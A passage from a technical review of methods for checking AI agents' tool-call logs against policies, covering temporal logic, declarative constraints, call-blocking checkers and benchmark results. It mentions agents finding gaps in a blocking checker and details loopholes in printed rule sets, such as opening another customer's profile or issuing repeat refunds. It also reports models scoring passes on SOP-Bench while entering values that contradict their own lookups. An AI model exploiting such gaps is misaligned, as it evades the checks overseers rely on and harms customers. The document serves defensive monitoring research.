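The last layer has the lowest weight because one arithmetic mistake early in a run can make every later argument wrong. The layers for order and number (L3 to L5) account for about 73% of the total weight.

The benchmark has twelve kinds of procedure built from loops, branches and lists, each at five levels of difficulty. The tools have names like `tool_a` and do integer arithmetic, which keeps outside knowledge from helping. A Python program carries out each procedure, records the correct calls and derives the constraints from that record. The correct runs contain between 2 and 50 calls. Seven models each made 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline setting the agent worked to the end without interference, and in the other two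 the checker blocked offending calls. These are the baseline results:

| Model | Whole sequence (L3) | Pairs (L4) | Compliance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.622 | 0.762 | 0.909 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.686 | 0.805 | 0.874 | 0.433 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.450 | 0.603 | 0.831 | 0.828 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.292 | 0.489 | 0.789 | 0.508 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.153 | 0.312 | 0.735 | 0.944 |
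| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.111 | 0.144 | 0.617 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.119 | 0.249 | 0.596 | 0.556 |

Every model scored lowest on the layer that covers the whole sequence. Models with higher compliance scores did not always get more answers right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right but scored only 0.735 for compliance, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.874 for compliance but got fewer than half the answers right. Across the 84 combinations of model and procedure, the correlation between compliance and correctness was 0.60.

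Elkoussy and Perez suggest that many of the ordering failures are shortcuts, in which a model skips a step or sends calls together that should be made in sequence. Results from the other layers support a milder reading for at least one model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 95% of the checks on the number of calls and 96% of those on exact arguments, so it mostly made the right calls but in a different order. In several of the procedures, the order makes no difference to the result. One applies the same tool to every number in a list and then adds up the results. An agent that takes the numbers in another order departs from the recorded sequence and may not follow the prompt exactly, but it has not used any result before obtaining it. Constraints derived from a single correct run can therefore penalize harmless changes in order, much as a reference path does, even when they are written in a language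 designed to avoid this.

### Language models as judges of order

Many evaluators skip the formulas and ask a language model whether a log follows the rules. Alamdari and colleagues tested how well models judge order unaided. They generated artificial logs in which each step describes a random animal, shape, colour and number, such as a red oval with the number 19 beside a deer. These steps need no interpretation, so any error must come from reasoning about time. Because the steps are random, a model also can't rely on what usually happens, such as a payment following an invoice, to guess the order.

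The model had to say whether the whole log satisfied a constraint, and half of the logs did. The simple constraint was `◇(A ∧ ○◇B)`, meaning that A occurs at some point and B occurs at some later step. The complex one was a branching tree with sixteen alternative sequences, all ending in the same event. Alamdari and colleagues then varied three things:

- **Distance.** The gap between the relevant events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple constraint, smaller models began to slip at a gap of about 10 and ended near chance, while the strongest models stayed accurate. On the complex constraint the strongest models declined too.
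- **Number of constraints.** The model judged between 1 and 20 constraints on the same log. Accuracy fell as the number rose, most clearly for smaller models on simple constraints and for all models on complex ones.
- **Propositions per step.** Each step described several numbered entities, only some of which mattered. The extra detail hurt smaller models on the simple constraint and all models on the complex one.

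In a further test with seven kinds of constraint, replacing informal English with precise English didn't reliably improve accuracy, and neither did adding the LTL formula. A progression checker makes no errors on these logs if the labels are correct, so Alamdari and colleagues left theirs out of the comparison.

The tests are good evidence that a model's judgment of order can get worse as a log grows, even when every event is clear, but they are weaker evidence of the cause. In the distance test, the logs got longer as the gap widened, so the effects of distance and length can't be separated. In the test with many complex constraints, the typical gap grew from about 23 steps with one constraint to 117 with five, so some of that decline may also come from distance. The models were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and had no tools. A newer model that could write and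 run a short script might avoid the problem altogether.

Random logs also lack most of the features that make real logs easy or hard to judge. In a real refund conversation, the steps follow from one another, so a model may detect a missing identity check because the conversation reads oddly without it. It could also wrongly infer that the check took place because one is normally expected. Real logs also require judgments that these tests deliberately excluded, such as whether "I suppose so" counts as consent. Most rules in operating policies are closer to the simple constraint than to the sixteen-branch tree, and the strongest models did well on the simple constraint.

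## Choosing between permitted paths and separate constraints

A flowchart permits only the paths drawn in it, whereas a list of constraints permits any run that violates none of them. *Imperative vs Declarative Processes Models* (2012) repeats a remark from a conference that year that imperative modelling makes everything illegal except the actions the model explicitly allows. In *Imperative versus Declarative Process Modeling Languages*, Pichler, Weber and colleagues (2012) explain that a declarative model with no constraints permits every possible run, and each new constraint removes some of them.

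Two more logs from the returns desk show the effect. In log H, the customer loses the connection after agreeing to the refund, and the agent verifies identity a second time before paying. No rule requires this, but most managers would welcome it. In log I, the agent makes a proper refund on order 17 and then opens order 52, which belongs to someone else. None of the five rules forbids this, because R1 requires the customer to be verified but doesn't require the order to be theirs.

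| Log | Events | Four-transition machine | Formulas for R1 to R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | verify, open, agree, verify, refund | rejects | pass |
| I | verify, open, agree, refund, open | rejects | pass |

The machine's rejection of log H is a false alarm, meaning that it marks a compliant trajectory as a breach. The formulas accept log I, and whether they are wrong to do so depends on the store's policy. If the policy has a line on privacy that the encoder left out, the result is a missed violation, a breach marked as compliant. If the policy has no such line, the formulas match it and the policy itself is at fault. The machine rejects log I only by luck, since it would also reject a harmless second look at order 17 at the same point.

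Leaving a harmless path out of a flowchart therefore causes false alarms, while leaving a prohibition out of a constraint list causes missed violations. False alarms are usually discovered when someone checks the flagged log and finds nothing wrong. Missed violations are harder to notice because hardly anyone rereads a log that passed. Agents may also find the gaps, as they did in the blocking experiment cited by Dantas and colleagues, who caution that the result comes from a single study and needs replication.

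An encoder can change either default without changing the notation. A constraint list can be partly closed with a formula such as `□(verify ∨ open ∨ agree ∨ refund)`, which fails any log containing an event of another kind. That would catch a call to a tool nobody had planned for, but not log I, where every event is one of these four kinds. Forbidden tools and call counts, as in the benchmark by Elkoussy and Perez, have a similar effect. An encoder can also open up a flowchart by giving each state a loop for every event that doesn't matter there. The closed default also depends on the labeler, because the machine cannot reject a log for unrecognised calls that the labeler silently drops.

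### Expressive power and size

A program can compile any LTLf formula into a finite-state machine using formula progression. Each formula that progression can produce becomes a state, with equivalent formulas merged, and each event becomes a transition from one formula to the next. R1 needs three states: the original formula, true and false. The three ordering formulas for R1 to R3 together need seven. Six of these record which of *verify*, *open* and *agree* have occurred, given that *open* cannot come before *verify*, and the seventh is for breaches. Compiling the formulas does not change their default, because the machine has a transition for every event in every state, so logs H and I still pass.

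The reverse translation is not always possible. LTLf cannot express the rule about an even number of steps, but a machine with only two states, Even and Odd, can. Every event moves the machine from one state to the other, and Even is both the start and the accepting state. Logs that consist of one event repeated show why LTLf fails. Once such a log is longer than the formula's nesting depth of temporal operators, adding another event no longer affects the verdict, although it always changes whether the number of events is even.

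A store would need this rule if one tool, say `toggle_hold`, both placed and lifted a hold on an account, and the policy required the agent to leave no hold behind. If the account starts without a hold, the agent has to call the tool an even number of times, which LTLf cannot express. A more detailed log usually solves this problem. If the log records the result of each call, the labeler can tell whether the hold is on, and LTLf is enough.

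Size is a more practical concern. Suppose a policy has 20 independent precedence rules, each with its own pair of events. Each rule is either still waiting for its first event or already satisfied, so one deterministic machine for all of them needs 2²⁰ states plus one for breaches, or just over a million. In the worst case, the size of the deterministic machine for a formula grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length. In *Declarative Versus Imperative Business Process Languages*, Silva, de Oliveira and colleagues (2014) ran into the problem when they tried the DECLARE software on a real business case. They found it unsuitable as the number of rules grew, and used their own tool, which offers the same templates without relying on LTL.

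Scoring a finished log rarely requires combining all the rules into one machine. Twenty separate machines with three states each, 60 states in all, give the same verdicts. The combined machine is needed only for tasks that consider the rules together, such as finding the permitted path closest to a log or testing whether two rules contradict each other.

A flowchart is shorter than a set of constraints when the procedure is a rigid sequence. The four-transition machine for the returns desk accepts exactly one log. A DECLARE specification that accepts only this log would need four templates to make each event occur exactly once, three precedence templates to put the events in order, and a formula to exclude all other events.

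### Adding one rule

Suppose the store decides that the agent must tell the customer how long a refund takes before issuing one. The constraint list gains one formula, `¬refund W inform`, and the others stay as they are. In the four-transition machine, the encoder has to insert a state and choose a specific place for the notice, even though the policy only requires it to come before the refund. The seven-state machine that allowed for different orderings grows to thirteen states.

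The new formula may still change what the old ones allow. Suppose one rule requires a confirmation message after every refund, and the store adds a second rule that each conversation must contain exactly one confirmation. A refund after the confirmation now forces the agent to break one of the rules, although neither rule alone forbids that refund. *Understanding Declare models* (Haisjackl, Barba and colleagues, 2014) calls such interactions hidden dependencies. When drawing the arrows of a flowchart, the encoder would have to decide whether a refund can follow the confirmation.

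Silva and colleagues directly compared the effort needed to change each kind of model. They taught both approaches to 40 students who had no modelling experience, divided them into two balanced groups and had each student model a software company's process, either as a workflow or as constraints. The workflow models met an average of 67% of the 14 requirements and the constraint models 60%, which is not a significant difference. The students then tried five test cases in turn and repaired the model after each failure. The model should accept the runs in cases 1 to 3 and reject those in cases 4 and 5.

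The declarative models did better on the first two cases. On case 1, 30% of them gave the right answer, against 12% of the workflows, and on case 2, 15% did, against none of the workflows. These percentages represent only a few students. More surprisingly, the declarative group also did better on the two runs that a model should reject. Silva and colleagues suggest that the workflow group had loosened its models so much to pass the earlier cases that the models then accepted wrong runs. If so, adding arrows to a flowchart to remove false alarms weakens the protection of its closed default and can make it miss violations.

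Neither workflows nor constraints were clearly faster to repair. The only significant difference was in case 3, where repairs took an average of about 3 minutes for workflows and 8½ for constraints. In case 2, workflows took nearly 12 minutes and constraints nearly 6, a slightly larger gap in the opposite direction, but it was not significant. Silva and colleagues conclude that workflows are easier to adjust, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

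### How well people read each form

Someone has to read an encoding to check whether it matches the policy. In *Declarative versus Imperative Process Modeling Languages*, Fahland, Luebke and colleagues (2009) drew on research into how programmers understand code to propose a hypothesis for later experiments. Imperative models should make it easier to find sequential information, such as what comes directly after a step, while declarative models should make it easier to find circumstantial information, such as the conditions under which a step is possible.

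Pichler and colleagues tested it on 27 students in Berlin and Innsbruck. They drew four processes twice each, once in BPMN, the standard flowchart notation for business, and once in ConDec, the graphical notation of DECLARE. Random letters replaced the names of the activities, so that nobody could guess the answers from common sense. Each student worked on two models of each kind and answered four sequential and four circumstantial questions about each model. These are the average numbers of correct answers out of four:

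| Type of question | BPMN | ConDec |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 3.26 | 2.61 |
| Circumstantial | 2.87 | 2.44 |
| Both | 3.06 | 2.53 |

Students did better on both types of question with the flowcharts, and answered faster, although constraints had been predicted to work better for circumstantial questions. But they knew flowcharts well and had little knowledge of constraint models, and Pichler and colleagues saw signs that the students were still learning the constraint notation during the experiment.

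Haisjackl and colleagues give a better idea of where readers go wrong. In two studies, one with nine participants and one with 16, they asked academics with some knowledge of Declare to think aloud while working on models of real processes. Four of the nine in the first study read the precedence constraint backwards, perhaps because its arrow looks much like an arrow in a flowchart. At the returns desk, this misreading would turn R1 into a duty to open an order after every identity check.

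In the second study, participants had to write both valid and invalid logs for a model. They got 62 of the 64 invalid logs right but only 46 of the 64 valid ones. Writing an invalid log requires understanding only one constraint, whereas a valid log has to satisfy all of them. When asked directly about hidden dependencies, participants answered 78% of the questions correctly. In the first study, where nobody prompted them, they had mentioned one in only 8 of 36 cases. Accuracy rose with the number of declarative models a person had analysed but had no significant link with experience of imperative ones. This makes it more plausible that lack of practice explains part of the gap that Pichler and colleagues found.

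Drawing the constraints as a diagram may not help beginners. *Do Declarative Process Models Help to Reduce Cognitive Biases* (2020) gave 75 people business rules in ordinary text, and those who also had a Declare diagram reasoned worse. Haisjackl and Zugal found that a textual notation for declarative models led to more errors, longer times and greater mental effort than a graphical one, but their text was a modelling notation rather than ordinary sentences. Both results are compatible with the view that plain sentences are easiest for a novice.

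These results matter for the people who approve an encoding or dispute a verdict. They have little bearing on a checker's accuracy, because a program doesn't misread arrows and applies the twentieth constraint as reliably as the first. To explain why log B failed, a reviewer needs only the formula for R1, and participants handled single constraints well. Confirming that an encoding accepts every proper log is harder, because the reviewer has to combine all the formulas, and participants made their errors when combining constraints. Sample logs can help with this. In a case study in *Empirical Evaluation of Test Driven Modeling*, domain experts preferred discussing test cases with the model builder to discussing the process model itself.

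### Mixed forms and the choice between them

Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graphs combine separate constraints with the running state of a machine. Each event has three flags, which show whether it has happened, whether it is still due and whether it is currently included. Arrows between events set the rules:

- a condition arrow from a to b means that a must happen before b can;
- a response arrow makes b due once a happens;
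- exclude and include arrows switch b off and on.

A log complies if each event was included and had its conditions met when it occurred, and if no included event is still due at the end. For R1 to R3, the three arrows of the prerequisite graph become condition arrows. If *refund* also excludes itself and *agree* includes it again, every refund needs a new agreement.

Because the flags change during the run, DCR graphs can also express the `toggle_hold` rule, which LTLf cannot. The encoder draws two events for the same tool, and each excludes itself and includes the other. Only the first is switched on at the start, and when it happens, it makes the second due. The log therefore complies only if it contains an even number of calls to the tool. Events without arrows can happen at any time, so actions are still permitted by default.

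Other hybrids are meant to help the reader. *Exploring how users engage with hybrid process artifacts* (2021) studied one that places a DCR graph beside annotated text and a simulation that users can step through. The practitioners in *Declarative Modeling* (2014) were more open to combining imperative and declarative techniques than to giving up flowcharts.

The usual advice is to choose the type of model that suits the process. Abbad Andaloussi gives airport security checks as a typical case for imperative models, which specify permitted paths, because the checks are fixed in advance and repeated endlessly. Processes based on law are given as a case for declarative models, which specify constraints. A procedure for restarting a payment server resembles the security check. Its safety depends on the order of steps, an improvised step is suspect even if nobody has forbidden it, and a false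 alarm takes up a few minutes of an engineer's time. The best argument for flowcharts is that nobody can list in advance everything an agent with many tools might do wrong.

Customer service is closer to the legal case, since customers bring up their requests in any order. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations contain a breach, and a tenth of the other 980 take a harmless path that is missing from the flowchart. A flowchart that catches all 20 breaches will also raise 98 false alarms. About five in six flags will then be false, and reviewers will soon stop reading them carefully. Written policies are also usually lists of requirements and prohibitions already, so an encoding that forbids every path it doesn't list scores the agent on rules it was never given.

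For most agent policies, it is therefore better to start with a list of constraints and restrict the agent to listed actions only where mistakes are serious. At the returns desk, the rule `□(write → refund)` would do this by requiring every write to be a refund, where *write* is true of any call that changes the store's records. Repeated lookups and the second identity check in log H are still allowed, and any other change to the records fails. Log I still passes because opening a stranger's order doesn't change the records, so privacy needs a separate rule.

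## Rules about amounts, identities and stored data

Log C, in which the agent opened order 17 and then refunded order 18, passes the formula `¬refund W open` because the formula has no place for an order's number. A variable supplies it:

for every order o: `¬refund(o) W open(o)`

Here `open(o)` is true only when the agent looks up order o, and `refund(o)` only when it refunds order o. The checker applies a separate copy of the rule to each order number in the log. The copy for order 17 passes because the agent never refunded that order. The copy for order 18 fails at step 4.

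*Soteria* expresses such rules in first-order logic, with quantifiers that range over the calls themselves. In that form, the rule is

`∀c: issue_refund. ∃d: get_order. d ≺ c ∧ d.order = c.order`

In words, every refund c must come after an order lookup d that named the same order. To evaluate the formula, a program searches the calls before each refund for a matching lookup. This takes at most n² comparisons for a log of n calls, and each further nested quantifier can multiply that limit by n. A log of 50 calls needs at most 2,500 comparisons, which take a computer no noticeable time.

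A more serious problem is that the quantifier covers only what appears in the log. Suppose the policy requires the agent to check all of a customer's orders before closing the account, and the agent opens only two out of five. A rule about every order in the log would pass, so the checker needs the full list from a tool result or the store's records.

### What a missing binding does

A short travel manual shows that leaving out the variable can also make a rule too strict. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use it to explain the rule language of their system, which blocks an agent's non-compliant calls and suggests better ones. The manual has three rules:

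- P1. Check the distance before any booking.
- P2. Book no flights for distances below 500 km.
- P3. Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat.

With x and y for the two ends of a route, and slightly shortened names, the first two become

P1: `¬(train(x, y) ∨ flight(x, y)) W distance(x, y)`

P2: `□(short(x, y) → □¬flight(x, y))`

Suppose an employee has two trips to make, one of 700 km from Toronto to Chicago and another of 200 km. Without x and y in P2, the 200 km result would prohibit flights on every route, including the one to Chicago. Without them in P1, a distance check for either trip would permit bookings for both. A missing binding therefore causes false alarms in a prohibition and missed violations in a prerequisite.

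The encoder also has to specify how to recognise the same entity in different calls. For each tool, MENTOR has a rule that computes a key from the call's arguments and result. It compares keys as text, ignoring case and surrounding spaces, so the order numbers `17` and `"17 "` match, but `17` and `#17` do not. If a proposition's name includes variables, its definition must also check their values. Anand and colleagues point out that `flight(x, y)` is true of any flight unless its definition compares the call's origin and destination with x and y.

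This mistake is easy to make even in a reviewed set of rules. One retail rule in *Soteria* requires an order to belong to the authenticated user. The printed formula requires an earlier profile lookup that lists the order, but it doesn't require the profile to belong to the authenticated user. An agent could authenticate one customer, open another customer's profile and cancel an order from it without breaking any of the printed rules. The error is the same as in log C, except that it involves customers instead of orders.

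### Looking up stored records

Some rules depend on facts that no tool call returned. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, let a rule query the company's records directly. One rule in their system, Agent-C, allows an order lookup only if the agent has already found the customer's account by email and that account owns the order. The ownership condition is

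`state(order_belongs_to(order_id)) == output(f)`

where f is the earlier account search. If the store's policy had a line on privacy, a condition like this would catch log I, in which the agent opened a stranger's order after a proper refund.

The tool developers have to write each of these queries as a function that reads the records without changing them. The queries also have to run before the call they check. If a policy allows the agent to cancel only pending orders and the checker queries the database after the run, every properly cancelled order will have the status "cancelled" and look like a breach. Agent-C avoids this by saving the answers in the log just before each call. Anyone scoring logs without saved answers would have to replay the run on a copy of the original database.

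*Soteria* handles the same retail policy without querying the records. Its rule allows a cancellation only if an earlier lookup of the same order returned the status "pending". But the status can change after the lookup. If the agent looks up a pending order and cancels it twice, both cancellations pass because the old result still satisfies the rule. MENTOR's language has a function, `last`, that reads only the most recent matching event, which helps if the agent has looked up the order again since the status changed.

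### Amounts and text

R2 also limits a refund to what the customer paid. One more condition expresses this:

`∀c: issue_refund. ∃d: get_order. d ≺ c ∧ d.order = c.order ∧ c.amount ≤ d.paid`

It is easy to check by hand. Log F is the one in which the agent refunds order 17 twice.

| Refund | Earlier lookup | Same order | Within the limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log A, step 4: order 17, $80 | step 2: order 17, $80 paid | yes | 80 ≤ 80 | pass |
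| Log C, step 4: order 18, $80 | step 2: order 17, $80 paid | no | – | fail |
| Log F, step 3: order 17, $80 | step 1: order 17, $80 paid | yes | 80 ≤ 80 | pass |
| Log F, step 7: order 17, $80 | step 5: order 17, $80 paid | yes | 80 ≤ 80 | pass |

If the limit covers the total, log F should fail. An encoder could add a formula that limits the sum of any two refunds on the same order to the price. That would catch log F but miss three $30 refunds on an $80 order, since each pair comes to only $60. Plain first-order logic has no operator for summing amounts over an unknown number of calls, so the encoder has to supply one. The checker then compares the order's running total with the price at each refund. In log F, the total is $80 at step 3 and $160 at step 7, where the log fails.

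Conditions on text are just as simple to evaluate but often only approximate the policy. The shop in Agent-C's tests allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues encode the second option as `contains(payment, "gift_card")`, which checks the payment method's name. By itself, this condition would accept someone else's gift card.

Every value in a finished log is known, so a program can run all of these checks by comparing values, without a solver. An SMT solver, which decides whether constraints over numbers, strings and other data can all hold at once, becomes useful when some values are missing. MENTOR uses one to correct a blocked call. If an employee has no urgent reason and the agent tries to book business class, the solver looks for a value that P3 permits, such as economy.

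*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) relies more heavily on a solver. It encodes the 1,242-word airline policy of τ²-bench as constraints on variables such as the time of booking. Before each tool call, a language model reads the conversation and fills in the variables that matter for that tool. The solver then checks whether the policy could permit the call given these values.

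This test permits any action that the rules don't exclude. One automatically generated version of the encoding had a cancellation rule of the form `within_24_hours → may_cancel`. For a booking made three days ago, `within_24_hours` is false, so the rule holds whether `may_cancel` is true or false. The solver can therefore set `may_cancel` to true, and the cancellation passes. To prevent this, the rule has to make `may_cancel` true if and only if one of the permitted grounds applies. Winston and colleagues found such gaps by running the benchmark and repaired them by hand.

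Variables that the model fails to fill have the same effect. Someone scoring logs could use the solver to check whether the call can be permissible and, separately, whether it can be impermissible. If both are possible, the log doesn't contain enough information for a verdict.

### From blocking calls to scoring logs

The builders of these systems wanted to stop bad calls before they happened, and measured them accordingly.

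| System | What its rules can refer to | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | order of calls, arguments, earlier results, stored records | 165 τ-bench tasks | 100% of runs followed the rules; Claude Sonnet 4.5 without it managed 93% in retail and 70% in the airline |
| *Soteria* | order of calls, arguments, results, which result a value came from | 207 tasks from three benchmarks | no violations with any of four models; without it, 42–90% of runs were free of violations |
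| Winston and colleagues | values at the time of the call, taken from the conversation | 50 τ²-bench airline tasks | invalid calls fell from about half of all write calls to 29%, with slightly fewer correct ones |

The same formulas can score finished logs, and an encoder can write stricter ones for that purpose. Agent-C's formulas cannot refer to the results of later calls, because those results don't exist yet when Agent-C has to decide. They can require the agent to send a confirmation email after a refund, but not that the email call succeeds. A finished log contains the result, so a scorer can check both.

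The perfect scores in the table are weak evidence of how well the formulas match the policies, because a system that refuses every call that would break its own rules will produce logs that follow those rules. The airline policy in *Soteria*, for example, sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the printed formula accepts either amount in either case. Three delayed passengers could receive $300 instead of $150, and the run would still count as free of violations. Winston and colleagues' result is less clear-cut because they report precision and recall of write calls. Some of the remaining 29% may be wrong choices that the policy allows.

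The runs without blocking are better evidence for scoring, because in those runs the formulas only check the logs. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 64% of τ²-bench's airline tasks according to the benchmark, but only 52% without a violation. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 52% and 28%. In one run that the benchmark passed, GPT-5.4-mini cancelled two reservations without first calling the tool that checks whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The rule requires that specific call, so an agent that worked out the answer from the flight dates in the reservation would also fail.

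### Unchecked arguments in SOP-Bench

A benchmark that ignores tool-call arguments can pass a large share of bad runs. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 2,000 tasks based on written procedures in 12 business domains. Its simulated tools return answers stored in advance, and a task succeeds if the agent's output matches the expected output.

In the patient-intake tasks, the agent must look up facts such as whether the patient's insurance is valid and pass the results to `registerPatient`. Anand and colleagues found in their own runs that the simulated `registerPatient` ignores its arguments and returns the stored answer for the patient. The scorer checks only the tools' outputs, so an agent can find that the insurance is valid, enter it as invalid, and still get credit for a correct registration.

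They ran 35 of these tasks five times with each model. In 68% of the successful runs by Qwen3-8B, and 48% of those by Llama 3.1 8B, the agent had called `registerPatient` with values that did not match the lookups. One formula for each value would catch this. With simplified names, the one for insurance is

`∀c: registerPatient. ∃d: validateInsurance. d ≺ c ∧ d.patient = c.patient ∧ d.status = c.insurance`

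Both models are small, and stronger ones may copy the values correctly. Nandi and colleagues report a perfect score for Claude 4.1 Opus on patient intake, but that score would be the same even if some of the arguments in its tool calls were wrong. They recommend that future work measure the accuracy of tool calls separately.

### What these formulas cannot settle

A checker can evaluate any first-order rule on a finished log if the log contains the values the rule refers to. Questions about all possible logs, such as whether two rules can ever conflict, are harder. Satisfiability in first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every such question, and the same is true of whole-number equations that multiply unknowns together. Anand and colleagues avoid the worst cases by giving the solver only quantifier-free formulas with linear arithmetic. Kamath and colleagues stop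 the solver after two minutes, and their algorithm discards any call the solver has not confirmed. Discarding unconfirmed calls is sensible when the aim is to block unsafe ones, but a scorer that treated them the same way would record every timeout as a breach.

Checking a rule also requires the data it depends on. If the store limits each customer to $500 in refunds a month, the log of one conversation can't show whether the agent respected the limit, unless the records include a running total. Similarly, a solver that searches for conflicts between rules only in logs of up to ten calls can miss a conflict that first appears at the eleventh. *Soteria* can verify an agent's plan for every possible tool result before the agent acts, but only if the plan never loops back to an earlier step.

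Other policies concern several runs at once. Suppose the store wants its agent to treat customers the same regardless of their names, but the agent gives one customer a goodwill refund and refuses another who has the same history and a different name. Each log may satisfy R1 to R5, so an auditor would find the problem only by comparing them. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. A formula for this one has to quantify over pairs of logs and require the same outcome whenever only the names differ. An auditor can produce such pairs by rerunning a conversation with the name changed. But a language model may respond differently to identical requests, so one mismatched pair is weak evidence that the name mattered, and the auditor has to compare refusal rates over many runs.

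## Deciding from tool calls and dialogue whether an event occurred

A checker can evaluate `¬refund W agree` only once a labeler has decided at which steps *refund* and *agree* are true. Alamdari and colleagues define a labeling function as

L: (I × O)⁺ → 2^P

where I is the set of inputs an agent can receive, O the set of outputs it can produce, and P the set of atomic propositions. The function takes the history up to the current step and returns the propositions that are true there. Sometimes the last entry is enough. A call to `get_order(17)` makes *open* true whatever came before it. But a customer's "sure" is consent if the agent has just proposed a refund, and something else if the agent has just asked the customer to hold.

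Propositions fall into four levels, from easiest to hardest to label:

1. a call with given arguments, which code can read directly;
2. a successful result, which code can read if the tool returns structured data;
3. a fact in free-text output, such as a supervisor's written reply;
4. a dialogue act, such as consenting, refusing or explaining.

For the third level, MENTOR, the call-blocking system that Anand and colleagues built, has a short list of possible labels for each tool that returns text. A language model picks one label or none. If the distance tool returns a sentence, the model reduces it to a label such as "≥500 km", which the formulas use like any other value.

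The terms of the returns-desk policy cover the whole scale.

| Rule | Term | Level |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | identity verified | 2 |
| R1, R2 | order opened | 1 |
| R2 | price paid | 2 |
| R2, R3, R4 | refund issued, and its amount | 1, or 2 if only completed refunds count |
| R3 | explicit consent | 4 |
| R4 | supervisor's approval | 2 if the tool returns yes or no, 3 if the supervisor writes a reply |
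| R4 | recalled item | 2 if the order has a recall field, 3 if only the product notes mention it |
| R5 | refusal, explanation, alternative offered | 4 |

Code can label everything in R1 and R2. For R4, the level depends on how the store built its tools. Making `request_approval` return "approved" or "denied" may well be easier than finding a better labeler.

### Linking the policy's words to the log

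Before labeling *open*, someone has to decide which tool calls count as opening an order. Researchers who translate English into temporal logic call this step grounding. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) separates grounding from lifting, which finds the phrases that stand for propositions, and from translating the logic that connects them. In one of the paper's warehouse sentences, a system has to link "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" to `search(wine_glass)`.

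Their benchmark, VLTL-Bench, covers a warehouse, traffic lights, and search and rescue. It pairs every formula with one log that satisfies it and one that violates it. Existing systems lifted phrases and translated the logic accurately but struggled with grounding. Many earlier evaluations missed this weakness because they assumed the grounding was already known. A follow-up from the same group, *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), shows the problem with an example. "Find the bookbag and then deliver it" correctly becomes `◇(prop1 ∧ ◇prop2)`, but no program can evaluate that formula on a log until someone defines the two propositions. For each proposition, the GinSign model chooses a predicate and then arguments of the right type. Its grounded formulas scored 95.5% for logical equivalence with the reference, 1.4 times the previous best.

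The sentences in VLTL-Bench come from templates and some are very odd English, so the results may not carry over to company manuals. Grounding also differs from labeling because it happens once per policy and a person can check the whole list of links by hand, whereas a labeler works on every step of every log. But a wrong link causes errors in every log. Suppose the store adds a tool called `search_orders` that lists a customer's orders with their prices. Until someone adds it to the definition of *open*, the R1 check will miss every order that an agent reads this way.

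### What counts as consent

R3 requires the customer's explicit consent before a refund. In log J, a parcel goes missing during the conversation.

| Step | Log J |
|---|---|
| 1 | `verify_identity` → match |
| 2 | `get_order(17)` → $95 paid, in transit |
| 3 | Message proposing an $80 refund on order 17, keeping $15 for delivery; customer replies "Sure, whatever" |
| 4 | `get_order(17)` → $95 paid, lost in transit |
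| 5 | `issue_refund(17, $95)` → done |

The log satisfies R1 and R2. Whether it satisfies R3 depends on three questions that the policy leaves open.

Readers could disagree about whether "Sure, whatever" is explicit. The customer agreed to a specific proposal, but a strict reader would say the rule includes the word "explicit" to exclude half-hearted answers like this one.

A customer who agreed to an $80 refund may not have consented to a $95 one. Most people would accept the difference because the customer gets more money. They would not accept a $95 charge when the customer had agreed to $80, and even a larger refund could be unwelcome if taking it closes a claim.

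The customer's consent may lapse when the order changes. At step 3 the customer agreed to terms for a parcel that was still on its way. Now that it is lost, the customer might prefer a replacement.

| "Sure, whatever" is explicit | $80 covers $95 | Consent lapses | Verdict on R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | pass |
| no | yes | no | breach |
| yes | no | no | breach |
| yes | yes | yes | breach |

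The log passes under only one of the eight combinations of answers, the one in the first row, and changing any answer in that row produces a breach.

If the labeler returns only true or false for *agree*, all three decisions are buried in its prompt. It is better to have it return a record such as `agree(order=17, amount=80)`. MENTOR's labeler does something similar with the agent's task, turning a written travel request into a pseudo tool call with a route, a class and an urgency flag. The second question then becomes a visible part of the rule:

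`∀c: issue_refund. ∃d: agree. d ≺ c ∧ d.order = c.order ∧ c.amount = d.amount`

Replacing the last `=` with `≥` lets the customer receive more than agreed but not less. If consent lapses, the encoder adds a formula for each order:

`□(changed → (¬refund W agree))`

Code can label *changed* by comparing each lookup with the previous lookup of the same order. A model is needed only for the first question. Keyword matching is too unreliable for it, since a search for "yes" misses "Sure, whatever" and matches "yesterday".

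### A model for the labels and a formula for the order

Alamdari and colleagues tested whether a language model is more useful as a labeler than as a judge of the whole log. Agents running on several models worked in three text environments, where they planned truck deliveries for 20 packages, cooked a meal, or used a thermometer in a simulated science lab. The agents had rules to follow, such as delivering package 2 before package 1, and sometimes broke them. The researchers then audited the logs in four ways:

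- a model read the log and the rules in English and reported violations;
- the model also saw examples of compliance and violation for each rule;
- the model saw the examples and the correct propositions at every step;
- the model only labeled propositions, and formula progression produced the verdicts, starting afresh after each one.

The labeler with a formula had the highest F1 of the methods tested over 40 runs, and even small labelers matched or beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges correct propositions did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events as well as with recognising events.

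Alamdari and colleagues produced the reference verdicts by running the same formulas through the same algorithm, using labels that code had extracted from the environment. The F1 score therefore measures labeling errors but not errors in translating the rules into formulas. If a formula misstated a rule, the mistake would affect both the labeler's verdicts and the reference verdicts, so the labeler could still get a perfect F1. A judge working from the English rule would be marked wrong for reading it correctly. The judges were also at a disadvantage wherever restarting the formula after a verdict gives a different count of violations from the one a reader would give.

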